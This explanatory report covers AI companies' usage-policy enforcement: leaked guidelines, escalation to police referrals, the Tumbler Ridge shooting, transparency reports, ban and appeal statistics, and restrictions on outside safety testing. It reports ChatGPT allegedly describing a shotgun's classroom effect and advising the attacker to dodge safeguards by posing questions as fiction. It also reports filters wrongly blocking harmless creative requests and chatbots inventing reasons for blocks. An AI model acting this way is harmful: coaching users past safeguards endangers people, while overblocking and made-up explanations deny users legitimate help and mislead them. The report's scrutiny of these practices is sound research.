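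Anthropic published the constitution on January 21, 2026, seven weeks after Willison's post about the extracted text. The constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long, about two and a half times as long as the text Weiss had obtained (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Its acknowledgments list 15 outside contributors who helped review it, two of them Catholic clergy.

Anthropic was probably already planning to publish the document when it leaked. When Askell confirmed the document was real, she said the company intended to release the full version soon. She said this after the text was circulating, so her statement alone doesn't prove that the plan came before the leak. But it would have been difficult to start from nothing in December, collect comments from 15 outsiders and finish a much longer document by late January. The leak may still have affected the publication date.

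### What followed the leaks

The fifth prediction was that a developer would publish a fuller version of its guidelines within about a year of a leak.

| Leak | What the company did | Fuller public text within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's contractor manual, 2012 | Fired the firm and revised the rules | No |
| Facebook Files and hate speech slides, 2017 | Published its reviewers' guidelines in April 2018 | Yes, with several other pressures at work |
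| TikTok's moderation rules, 2019 and 2020 | Relaxed political restrictions, at a disputed date | The Intercept still found the public guidelines vague in March 2020 |
| Meta's chatbot standards, 2025 | Removed the passages on romantic talk with children | Declined to release the revised document |
| Text extracted from Claude, 2025 | Confirmed that the document was real | Yes, but probably already planned |

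Publication clearly followed a leak in two of the five cases, and in both the company had other reasons to publish. Companies also publish such documents without a leak, as OpenAI did with its first Model Spec. The prediction should therefore be only that a leak can make a company withdraw a rule it cannot defend in public, especially when a reporter asks specifically about that rule. Meta's response fits this prediction well, because the company dropped the passages on children and kept others that Reuters had also questioned.

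The second prediction, that internal guidelines come before the public text and go beyond it, fits the evidence better than the first. Facebook's and TikTok's moderators and Meta's AI contractors all worked with distinctions that users could not read, and Anthropic trained Claude on its document before publishing it. However, leaks are a biased sample. A company that enforces only its published rules has nothing to leak, and a leaked manual that matched the public text would not make the news. These cases show that a gap between internal and public guidelines existed at three companies (Meta, which owns Facebook, TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Anthropic), but they are weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

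Meta's case also goes beyond the prediction. Facebook's internal rules mostly added detail to its public ones, but Meta's chatbot standards contradicted the company's stated policy. In early 2025, a contractor following the internal standards could have marked a chatbot's romantic roleplay with a 14-year-old as acceptable, while an outside tester relying on the stated policy would have marked it as a failure.

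## Enforcement against users and reports to the police

A usage policy affects people mainly through what the company does when it thinks someone has broken it. AI companies sometimes respond by having staff read private conversations that no other user could have reported.

### From a refusal to a police report

The table lists the steps an AI company can take, from the mildest to the most serious.

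| Step | What happens | What a mistake costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The model declines the request | An answer, unless rewording the request works |
| Block | A separate classifier stops the request or the answer | An answer, often with less explanation |
| Warn | The company tells the user that a request may have broken the rules | Worry, and perhaps reluctance to make permitted requests |
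| Limit | The company slows the account or withholds some features | Part of the service |
| Suspend | The company closes the account for a time | The whole service, temporarily |
| Ban | The company closes the account for good | The whole service, unless an appeal succeeds |
| Report | The company tells the police or another authority about the user | Privacy, and possibly a visit from the police |

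Companies don't always work through these steps in order. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company aims to revoke access as soon as it finds an offense that warrants a ban. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to keep the user from opening new ones.

OpenAI finds potential violations with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it for closer investigation. OpenAI reports only the most serious cases to the police.

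Anthropic and OpenAI both report child sexual abuse material, which they can do without predicting what anyone will do next. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. Reporting a threat of violence is harder because the company has to judge whether the person means it.

Users can learn little about these steps from the policies. Of the 14 tools Gao and colleagues studied, only three had policies that mentioned warnings, and five had policies that tied account penalties specifically to generating prohibited content. The policies did not distinguish between kinds of violation, except for some illegal material. Platforms often treat violations differently, for example by removing copyright violations at once but investigating alleged misinformation first.

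### Acting on suspicion

Anthropic's 2025 usage policy introduced its penalties with the words "If we learn that you have violated." The November 2026 version uses the words "If we suspect that you may have violated our Usage Policy."

The new wording describes automated detection more accurately, because a classifier estimates how likely it is that a conversation breaks a rule, and a company that waited for certainty would rarely act. But the new wording also gives users less protection. Suppose a chemistry teacher asks a series of questions about explosives for a lesson on a mining disaster. Anthropic now needs only to suspect that she has broken the policy before penalizing her, whereas under the 2025 wording it would have needed to conclude that she had.

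The same condition applies to every penalty, so the text lets Anthropic close an account on the same suspicion that would justify a warning. The company may well require more evidence for a ban in practice, but users can't check this. The fixed set of requests described earlier as a test for category drift would also not detect a change in enforcement, because every request could keep its classification while more people lost access.

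Anthropic's statement that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" is somewhat reassuring. A real-time filter classifies text, often without information about who wants it or why, and a company may set it to stop doubtful cases because a block harms the user less than a ban. Most people who trigger the filter may have done nothing wrong. However, the words "by itself" allow Anthropic to count a block as evidence alongside other signs, and ten blocks in one evening might be enough to raise suspicion.

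The verification programs help legitimate professionals whose work predictably triggers blocks. Anthropic's policy permits security testing with the system owner's authorization, but a filter cannot verify that a bank has hired a tester. The tester can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards, so that Anthropic checks eligibility once instead of guessing at every request.

The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biologists, although the underlying policy is less clear. Anthropic prohibits modifying biological agents "to adjust or optimize" their virulence. Read literally, this covers researchers who weaken a virus to make a vaccine. The clause appears under a heading about weapons, which suggests that Anthropic didn't intend to cover them, but it has no explicit exception for research, unlike the section on computer security.

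People outside these programs face a further difficulty when a filter wrongly blocks them, because working around the block may itself break the policy. Anthropic forbids users to bypass its safeguards intentionally, and all 14 tools in Gao and colleagues' study had a similar rule. A novelist whose harmless scene is blocked may therefore commit a first violation by rewording it until the filter lets it through.

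### Six tools on Reddit

Gao and colleagues also studied how users experienced enforcement. In October 2024 they searched seven Reddit forums for 16 words such as "banned," "filter" and "appeal." The forums covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Midjourney, Perplexity and the image generator in Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers read the 5,185 posts they found and kept 1,123 about moderation of creative work such as stories and pictures. They then analyzed a random sample of 130 posts with 3,839 comments, and at least two people coded each one.

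The posts contained examples of successful moderation at all six tools, which blocked requests for pornography, scams and hate speech. Users of three tools expressed satisfaction with this. But the researchers also found several kinds of complaint about blocks:

- **Harmless requests (five tools).** One user could not ask for a "headshot," meaning a portrait, apparently because the word also has a violent sense. Requests for pictures of children could trigger filters meant for child abuse.
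- **Inconsistent decisions (five tools).** Copilot's image generator refused to show Batman marrying Catwoman but accepted a wedding between Nightwing and Starfire, who are also copyrighted characters.
- **Disregard for context (all six).** Filters treated horror and fantasy writing as violent, and romance or artistic nudity as sexual. Users had similar trouble with historical and educational material.

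The complaints about context differ from the others because the written rules did prohibit many of the blocked requests, at least broadly. These users wanted the rules to make more room for fiction, so a more accurate filter would not satisfy them.

Users of five tools also complained about explanations. They often received only a general notice that they had violated the policy or a sentence such as "I can't assist with that request." Some asked the chatbot for the reason, but it had no information about why a separate filter had acted and might generate a made-up answer. Gemini refused to write a script for a relaxation video with hypnosis and finger snaps, and its stated reason was that this could be dangerous and needed a professional.

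Users of three tools complained about appeals. One person took five months to recover an account that OpenAI had banned over image requests. A Midjourney user who appealed against a block received another automated message saying the prompt probably broke the rules. A user of a third tool, an image generator, received so many unexplained warnings that they stopped trying new ideas and then stopped using it.

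These findings show what kinds of mistakes happen but not how often. People are more likely to post about a ridiculous block than about an ordinary answer, and the researchers had to rely on users' accounts of what they had asked for. Counting tools is also a crude measure, because a complaint that appeared once about Midjourney and 50 times about ChatGPT would count as affecting two tools. The researchers found only seven relevant posts about Perplexity. The tools have changed considerably since 2024, so these errors may no longer occur.

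### Errors and appeals on platforms

Gao and colleagues review earlier research on platforms, which found much the same problems: biased and inconsistent automated decisions, poor explanations and ineffective appeals. The scale is better documented for platforms. Facebook, for example, received tens of millions of appeals in half a year.

Facebook users can appeal decisions on individual posts, but the few AI tools with a documented appeal process mostly limited it to account restrictions. The FAQ for DreamStudio, an image generator, told users who disliked a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

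The advice to reword a blocked request has some merit, because rewording usually takes seconds, whereas an appeal might take days. When Facebook wrongly removes a post, the user loses the post, its audience and its comments, and only Facebook can restore them. The case for appeals is much stronger for bans than for blocked requests, since a banned user has nothing to reword. Users still need some way to complain about blocks, because a company won't fix a filter that wrongly blocks the word "headshot" if it never hears about the problem.

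### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists the victims as her mother, her stepbrother, five students and an educational assistant at a school. At least 25 other people were injured, and the attacker killed herself.

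OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) revealed this later in February, citing people familiar with the matter. Over several days in June 2025, she had described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system flagged the conversations. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

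OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the main steps in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers found that the account had broken the usage policy and banned it. They also considered referring it to the police but "did not identify credible and imminent planning," OpenAI's threshold for a referral. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it also weighs privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family.

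After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning offenders had missed. When a company bans a user without telling the police, it can lose sight of the person it was worried about, while the police never learn of the concern.

It is hard to say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Local police had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. With that history, they might have taken a warning about violent fantasies more seriously than OpenAI's reviewers did, who presumably didn't know about the visits. But the attack happened even though the police had already acted on strong evidence of danger.

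Outsiders also can't judge whether OpenAI applied its own threshold correctly, because they haven't seen the conversations. When British Columbia sued the company, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history.

In September 2026, the magazine Mother Jones described alleged exchanges between the attacker and ChatGPT. According to *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (The Canadian Press, 2026), ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised the attacker to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If that is accurate, enforcement failed at the first step, when the model should have refused. The Canadian Press doesn't specify which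 of the attacker's accounts the exchanges came from. This matters because OpenAI's reviewers had examined only one of them before the attack.

### New criteria and the limits of October 2026

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria "more flexible" with advice from mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts. The new criteria cover users who may be dangerous but have not discussed "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. She said that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

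Those three details closely resemble the ones in Facebook's old test for a credible threat, and they have the same weakness, because a dangerous person may leave them out. But OpenAI's staff can spend much longer on each case than Facebook's reviewers could, so they can apply a standard that requires judgment instead of the fixed rule Facebook needed.

O'Leary said only that the change came "several months ago." Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer repeated questions about when it happened. If OpenAI loosened the criteria before the attack, a review of its recent bans might have led it to the shooter's account in time. The minister later asked for such a review of older cases, and Sam Altman told him it was already underway, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety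 reasons*. Altman apologized to the town in April.

OpenAI now refers many more people to the police. It used to refer 15 to 30 cases in a typical year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarizes a later Wall Street Journal report. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals. At that pace it would make at least 800 a year, about 27 times the top of the old range.

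*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes further changes that OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026. ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if a question looks harmless and the account shows no sign of violent intent. A 16-year-old who asks how to clean a hunting rifle may get less help than before. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behavior, so some adults will face the same limits until they prove their age.

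Other changes apply to everyone. ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they obtained them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. It can still discuss the effects on victims and the warning signs. It will also be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

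OpenAI wrote that its limits on answers about past attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking." Six months earlier, it had said it aimed to allow neutral questions about violence for factual, historical or educational reasons, while leaving out operational instructions. A historian of school shootings now loses some answers available in any newspaper archive, but a would-be attacker can't get more information by claiming to be a historian or a novelist.

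This fits fairly well with the third prediction, that companies redraw categories after incidents. The new limits blocked the fictional framing that Mother Jones had described about five weeks earlier. The looser referral criteria are weaker evidence because, by OpenAI's account, it may have adopted them before the attack. OpenAI changed what the model would answer and what reviewers would do about a violation, but neither change required new wording in the usage policy, which already prohibited violence.

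### Ten attackers in a million accounts

Any referral threshold has to balance missed attackers against harmless people whom the company reports. Suppose reviewers examine one million flagged accounts, and ten belong to people who will carry out an attack. With a loose threshold, the reviewers refer nine of the ten attackers and wrongly refer 1 percent of everyone else:

attackers referred = 10 × 0.9 = 9

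harmless people referred = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

With an error rate of 1 percent, only about one referral in 1,100 would concern a real attacker, because harmless people far outnumber attackers. The table adds two stricter thresholds, also with invented figures.

| Threshold | Error rate for harmless people | Attackers referred | Attackers missed | Harmless people referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
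| Strict | 0.01 percent | 4 | 6 | 100 |
| Middle | 0.1 percent | 7 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Loose | 1 percent | 9 | 1 | 10,000 |

The middle threshold identifies three more attackers than the strict one and reports 900 more harmless people, or 300 for each additional attacker. The loose threshold identifies only two more attackers than the middle one and reports another 9,000 harmless people, or 4,500 for each additional attacker. Many people would accept 300 unnecessary police inquiries for a chance to stop a school shooting, but far fewer would accept 4,500. Police who receive thousands of weak warnings might also overlook the strong ones.

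The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the police do with a referral. A false alarm does little harm if an officer only checks a name against existing records, but it is much more serious if armed officers go to the house. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, a records check would have turned up the earlier visits.

A company can also reduce errors without moving the threshold by gathering better evidence before it decides. OpenAI now has mental health and behavioral experts assess difficult cases. CIPPIC, a Canadian public interest law clinic, describes discussions about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone notifies the police. That might spare some families a police visit, but more people would read the conversations.

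OpenAI could place the quarter's 200 referrals in this table only if it knew how many of the people it referred were dangerous and how many dangerous people it missed. The second number is especially hard to learn because a missed attacker is usually discovered only after an attack.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else. A man who has violent thoughts about a former boss may want help controlling them, but if he expects ChatGPT to report him, he may keep them to himself. Reporting could discourage the conversations most likely to calm someone down. OpenAI accepted a version of this argument in cases involving suicide risk. In September 2025 it cited privacy as its reason for not telling the police about users who might harm themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

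Mistakes would also affect some users more than others. Gao and colleagues found that filters often misjudged people writing dark fiction. A wrongly blocked scene would annoy a crime writer, but if the same misreading led to a report, the police could visit the writer's home.

The usual reply is that violence against others threatens people who never agreed to the risk. A student can't protect herself from a plan she doesn't know about, and the company may be the only other party that knows. OpenAI's staff have already read the conversation by the time they consider a referral, so the user has lost some privacy even if they don't refer it. A referral takes away more privacy, since the police can question or detain someone, but OpenAI reserves referrals for imminent and credible risks to others.

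This reply is persuasive when someone names a school and a date, but less so under the flexible criteria, which allow a referral without those details. OpenAI says it assesses risk with "structured criteria" but does not list them in its April statement, so the man with violent thoughts can't tell how much he may safely say. OpenAI could publish invented examples of conversations it would and would not report. These would help honest users more than attackers, while publishing the criteria in full might help some attackers avoid detection.

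In February 2026, Canadian privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behavior to the police, so OpenAI had broken no reporting duty under that law. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, argued that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and called for one national standard. CIPPIC likewise argued that enforceable obligations were needed because of the gap between OpenAI's promises and its concrete plans.

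Canada's Bill C-34, which Parliament had not passed as of late September 2026, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have protocols for crises involving violence or suicide. The Canadian Press' account of the bill mentions no common threshold for telling the police. Without one, two companies could each follow their own rules and reach opposite decisions about whether to report the same conversation.

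## Transparency reports and outside scrutiny

Nobody outside OpenAI can check how many of its police referrals were justified. The same problem affects most enforcement at AI companies, because conversations are private and the public depends on figures the companies choose to release. Social media companies began publishing such figures in 2010.

### How platform reporting developed

In April 2010 Google published the number of requests for user data and for removals that it had received from each government in the previous half-year. Brazil and the United States had each made more than 3,500 requests for data. For China, Google showed only a question mark because Chinese officials treated censorship demands as state secrets. Twitter released similar figures in 2012, and Facebook followed in 2013, soon after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. These early reports contained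 little information about the far larger number of posts that companies removed under their own rules.

Facebook published its first enforcement report in May 2018. In the first quarter of that year, it had acted on 2.5 million pieces of hate speech, and its own systems had found 38 percent of them before anyone complained. The same month, digital rights groups and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, which asked platforms to report how many posts and accounts they removed under each rule, tell affected users the reason, and offer an appeal to a person who had not made the original decision.

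The European Union then made some of this compulsory through its Digital Services Act (DSA). A platform that restricts a post must give the user a statement of reasons. Since September 2023 the largest platforms have also had to send these statements, without personal data, to a public database. Each entry lists the rule, the penalty and whether the platform used automation. The database now has billions of entries. It covers only services that spread users' content to the public, so it leaves out private conversations with chatbots.

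AI companies publish separate DSA reports, but these cover only part of the companies' activity. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers the features of Claude.ai that fall under the law and describes how Anthropic and its search provider act against web addresses that lead to illegal or prohibited material. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers only activity in the EU.

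### What the usual measures leave out

Platform reports rely mainly on three rates:

prevalence = violating views in a random sample / all views in the sample

proactive detection rate = violations found before a user reported them / all violations acted on

appeal overturn rate = decisions reversed on appeal / all appeals

Prevalence is the only one of these measures that accounts for violations the company missed. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages. The company finds 95 of them, users report another five, and it removes all 100. Its proactive detection rate is 95 percent, although 900 of the messages are still online.

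The measures also need some changes for chatbots. A platform counts views, so a hateful post that a million people saw weighs far more than one nobody saw. A chatbot conversation usually has one reader, and counting conversations gives a request for a spam email the same weight as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. The proactive detection rate is almost useless for chatbots because the company will have found nearly every violation itself. The only person who could report a conversation is often the one breaking the rules.

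Raw totals are harder still to interpret. The number of removals depends on both the amount of abuse and the share of it that the company detects:

removals = violations × share detected

| Situation | Violations | Share detected | Removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 30 percent | 3,000 |
| Abuse doubles | 20,000 | 30 percent | 6,000 |
| Detection improves | 10,000 | 60 percent | 6,000 |

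Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell whether the service has become more dangerous. A broader rule could double removals too.

In 2020, for example, Facebook acted on 9.6 million pieces of hate speech in the first quarter and 22.5 million in the second. Facebook attributed the increase to improving its automated detection in English and expanding it to Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian. That is plausible, but Facebook had not yet published an estimate of hate speech's prevalence, so outsiders could not rule out that hate speech had also increased.

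### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 and 690,000 for the next six months (Anthropic, 2025), then 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The figures for the first half of 2026 attracted attention in China that October, when the technology outlet 新智元 reported them in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026).

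| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 percent |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 percent |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 percent |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 percent |

Bans increased almost eightfold between the last two periods. More users, more abuse and better detection could each have contributed, but the totals do not separate their effects.

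Anthropic also changed the reasons it lists for banning accounts. In August 2025 it listed only violations of its usage policy, but by January 2026 it had added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its supported regions policy. A programmer banned for using Claude in an unsupported country may now count the same in the total as someone banned for writing ransomware. The Santa Clara Principles call for separate numbers for each rule, partly because a combined total hides such differences.

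The figures can't support 新智元's conclusions that appeals were close to useless and that Anthropic would rather ban 10,000 people wrongly than let one offender through. An overturn rate of 10.6 percent would be far too low if most people who appealed had done nothing wrong, but generous if nearly all of them had broken the rules. The rate also tripled in six months, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more carefully.

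Only about 3.5 percent of the bans in early 2026 led to an appeal, and the 42,000 reversals amount to about 0.4 percent of all bans. The reversal rate is a poor measure of the true error rate because some wrongly banned users give up or open another account, and a spammer who registered 5,000 accounts has no reason to appeal every ban. Anthropic could estimate the error rate by having staff re-examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

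### Child-safety reports

OpenAI and Anthropic publish how many reports of suspected child sexual abuse material they make to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI made 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). It made 126,597 in the first half of 2026.

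The first of those increases is about 79-fold, but part of it may come from how OpenAI grouped content into reports. The 947 reports in 2024 covered 3,252 pieces of content, or more than three each, while in 2025 there were slightly more reports than pieces of content. The number of pieces of content still rose about 23-fold. OpenAI notes that it may submit several reports about the same user or item, and that its totals include supplemental reports.

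Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. It said it used hash matching to find known abuse images in the first period, and added classifiers in the second, which can recognize images that are not in any database. The eightfold increase may therefore reflect better detection, more uploads, or both.

Google also publishes its NCMEC reports but, as Ars Technica noted, does not specify how many relate to AI. This prevents a direct comparison between its AI products and OpenAI's. NCMEC found that reports involving generative AI rose 1,325 percent between 2023 and 2024.

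### Government requests and accounts of misuse

OpenAI's reports on government requests closely resemble the ones Google introduced in 2010. The table combines OpenAI's figures for late 2024 and late 2025 with figures for early 2026 from its *Trust & transparency* page. Content requests are for what users wrote or received, and non-content requests are for other account data.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
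|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose from 71 to 794 in a year and a half. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. These reports cover data that governments asked for, so they leave out cases where OpenAI decides on its own to contact the police, as it considered doing before the Tumbler Ridge attack.

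Anthropic discloses less about national security requests. It reports them once a year, after a year's delay, and only as a broad range. For 2024 it reported between 0 and 99 requests targeting between 0 and 99 accounts, so it may have received none.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also publish accounts of individual misuse cases, which include details that totals leave out. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) found that AI directly carried out or coordinated the work in most of the operations it described, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Security teams can learn from these cases, but Anthropic selected them, so the finding applies only to the operations in the report.

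Some basic numbers are still missing. In *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, Gahntz (2023) asked whether AI companies should report how often they rejected users' prompts, and why. Three years later, neither Anthropic's enforcement figures nor OpenAI's transparency page included this information. OpenAI's page also lacked worldwide totals for bans, appeals and police referrals. Without figures on refusals and blocks, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that reduced misuse also turned away many legitimate users in the process.

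### Five conversations out of 250,000

Anthropic came closest to measuring prevalence in its October 2026 election study. It used Anthropic Insights, a tool in which Claude reads a sample of conversations, answers fixed questions about each one and reports only combined results.

Anthropic found that about 5.75 percent of US conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and that users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent.

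The violation rate of 0.002 percent would represent five conversations if it applied to the whole sample of 250,000. But the percentages are for US conversations, so the count depends on how many of the sampled conversations came from the United States. If 100,000 did, the rate would represent two conversations.

Even with five, chance matters a great deal. Counts of rare, independent events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for a given average. If the true average were 1.6 violations per sample, Anthropic would find five or more only 2.5 percent of the time. If it were 11.7, Anthropic would find five or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. Those two averages are the limits of the 95 percent range:

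1.6 / 250,000 ≈ 0.0006 percent

11.7 / 250,000 ≈ 0.005 percent

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about one conversation in 150,000 to one in 21,000. With two violations in 100,000 conversations, the range would be wider, from about 0.0002 to 0.007 percent. Both calculations assume the violations are unrelated. If one person produced three of the five, the estimate is less certain than the first range indicates.

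Labeling errors could matter more than chance. Anthropic (2026), describing a research program that used the same tool, warned that a poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying text. If Claude wrongly labeled one harmless conversation in 100,000 as a violation, those errors would account for two or three of the five.

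Claude could also miss violations. The operator of a fake news network might request each article in a separate conversation, and none of the conversations would look deceptive on its own.

The choice of denominator also affects how worrying the violations sound. About 0.51 percent of the sample, or 1,275 conversations, concerned elections or voting. Five violations are one in 50,000 of the whole sample, but one in 255 of the election conversations. The whole sample is the better denominator for judging how much of Claude's use breaks these rules, and the smaller group is better for judging how often election conversations do.

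The week of the study also came before the final stage of the campaign. On Election Day, more than 5 percent of US conversations concerned elections or voting, about ten times the earlier share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If the same proportion of these conversations broke the rules, the overall rate that day would have been about 0.02 percent. Anthropic reported that misuse remained rare.

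Customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which cites the company's filing for its planned share sale. This figure is very different from the election study's, but the two don't conflict, because the revenue figure covers more rules and products and measures customers' spending. A large customer may add millions of dollars to it even if most of that customer's requests are harmless. But a reader who knew only the election figure could easily conclude that rule-breaking hardly affects Anthropic's business.

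### Counting actions before measuring harm

The sixth prediction was that companies would first report their own actions and only later, if at all, estimate how common violations were. Anthropic fits this well. It was publishing ban totals by February 2025, but its estimate for election violations came 20 months later and covered only one part of the policy.

OpenAI fits this pattern less well. For years it has published figures on its reports to NCMEC and on government requests, but no general violation rate. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts doesn't break the usage policy, so this was an estimate of possible harm rather than of violations. OpenAI released it without having published worldwide ban totals.

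Facebook's history also doesn't fit the prediction neatly. Its first enforcement report, in 2018, already included prevalence estimates for some categories, such as nudity, which made up an estimated seven to nine of every 10,000 views. Facebook didn't publish an estimate for hate speech until two and a half years later. Reviewers agree more readily on what counts as nudity than on what counts as hate speech, so a company can measure nudity sooner.

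Companies usually publish ban counts before prevalence estimates, partly because of cost. A company records each ban when it imposes one, but to estimate prevalence, someone has to label a large sample in which nearly everything is harmless. Facebook needed people to do this labeling, but Anthropic can use Claude, so cost should delay AI companies less than it delayed platforms. Privacy is a better reason for caution, because almost all the conversations in a random sample come from people who did nothing wrong. Still, Anthropic published a rate in its election study without releasing anyone's conversation, and it could do the same for fraud or malware.

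### Testing a model without permission

Outsiders can also test a model by sending it prohibited requests and recording the answers. In November 2026 OpenAI kept its ban on "unsolicited safety testing" and still did not define the term.

Suppose a graduate student asks ChatGPT for 500 phishing emails to see how many it will write. She is testing its safety, and OpenAI did not ask her to. The new text allows customers to use OpenAI's models for "research" and for "model evaluation and benchmarking," but OpenAI put that permission in the section on training other models and limited it with the words "within these boundaries." The student can be fairly sure that her project doesn't break the training rules, but it may still violate the ban on safety testing.

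OpenAI has some reason to restrict such tests. It can't tell the student from a criminal by looking at 500 requests for phishing emails, and a general exception for research would give criminals an excuse. A careless researcher might also publish a working method for bypassing the safeguards. But criminals will ignore the ban, so it mainly deters people who care about complying, such as academics whose universities review their projects.

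Davidson and colleagues argued that the companies' terms would prohibit research on breaching guardrails, whether or not researchers called it red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They pointed out that organizations are beginning to try AI in job interviews and police interviews, and that some models' terms block academics from testing such uses. They proposed basing a "Research Use" addendum on existing academic licenses for commercial software and datasets.

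Davidson and colleagues also worried that companies developing their own AI might not be allowed to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models as benchmarks. OpenAI's November text has largely settled that for its own models.

An earlier proposal would protect testers more directly. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues, including Klyman, called for a safe harbor in which companies would promise not to sue researchers who tested models in good faith and disclosed problems responsibly. Companies would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and would let independent reviewers, such as universities, help decide who qualified. The second promise matters because a suspension can end a project without a lawsuit. Midjourney, for example, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that it would produce images closely resembling scenes from films.

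The exemptions companies offer depend mostly on the company's approval. OpenAI could extend its case-by-case exceptions to testers, although the only example it spells out is national security and law enforcement. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have paid selected outsiders to attack their safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten restricted biology questions, but participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Such programs can find serious flaws, but they are less useful for public scrutiny because the company chooses the testers and the target and can restrict what the testers publish.

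### Facebook's treatment of outside researchers

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which collected data from Facebook without the company's permission. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. The researchers used the copies to study how advertisers targeted voters and to find political ads that Facebook had failed to label.

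In October 2020 Facebook told the researchers to stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. It said the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Disabling the accounts also cut the researchers off from tools that Facebook provided for studying ads and public posts.

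One of those tools was CrowdTangle, which Facebook had bought in 2016. It showed how widely people shared and commented on public posts. Journalists used it to publish lists of the posts that drew the most reactions, and many of these were often by right-wing commentators. Facebook argued that the lists misrepresented what most users saw because they didn't measure views. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, contains more data in some respects, but researchers have to apply for access and most commercial newsrooms do not qualify.

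OpenAI's ban on unsolicited testing resembles the action against the Ad Observatory, because in both cases the company can use its terms to stop unauthorized research. CrowdTangle has no close AI equivalent, because most chatbot conversations are private and giving journalists a searchable collection of them would seriously breach users' privacy.

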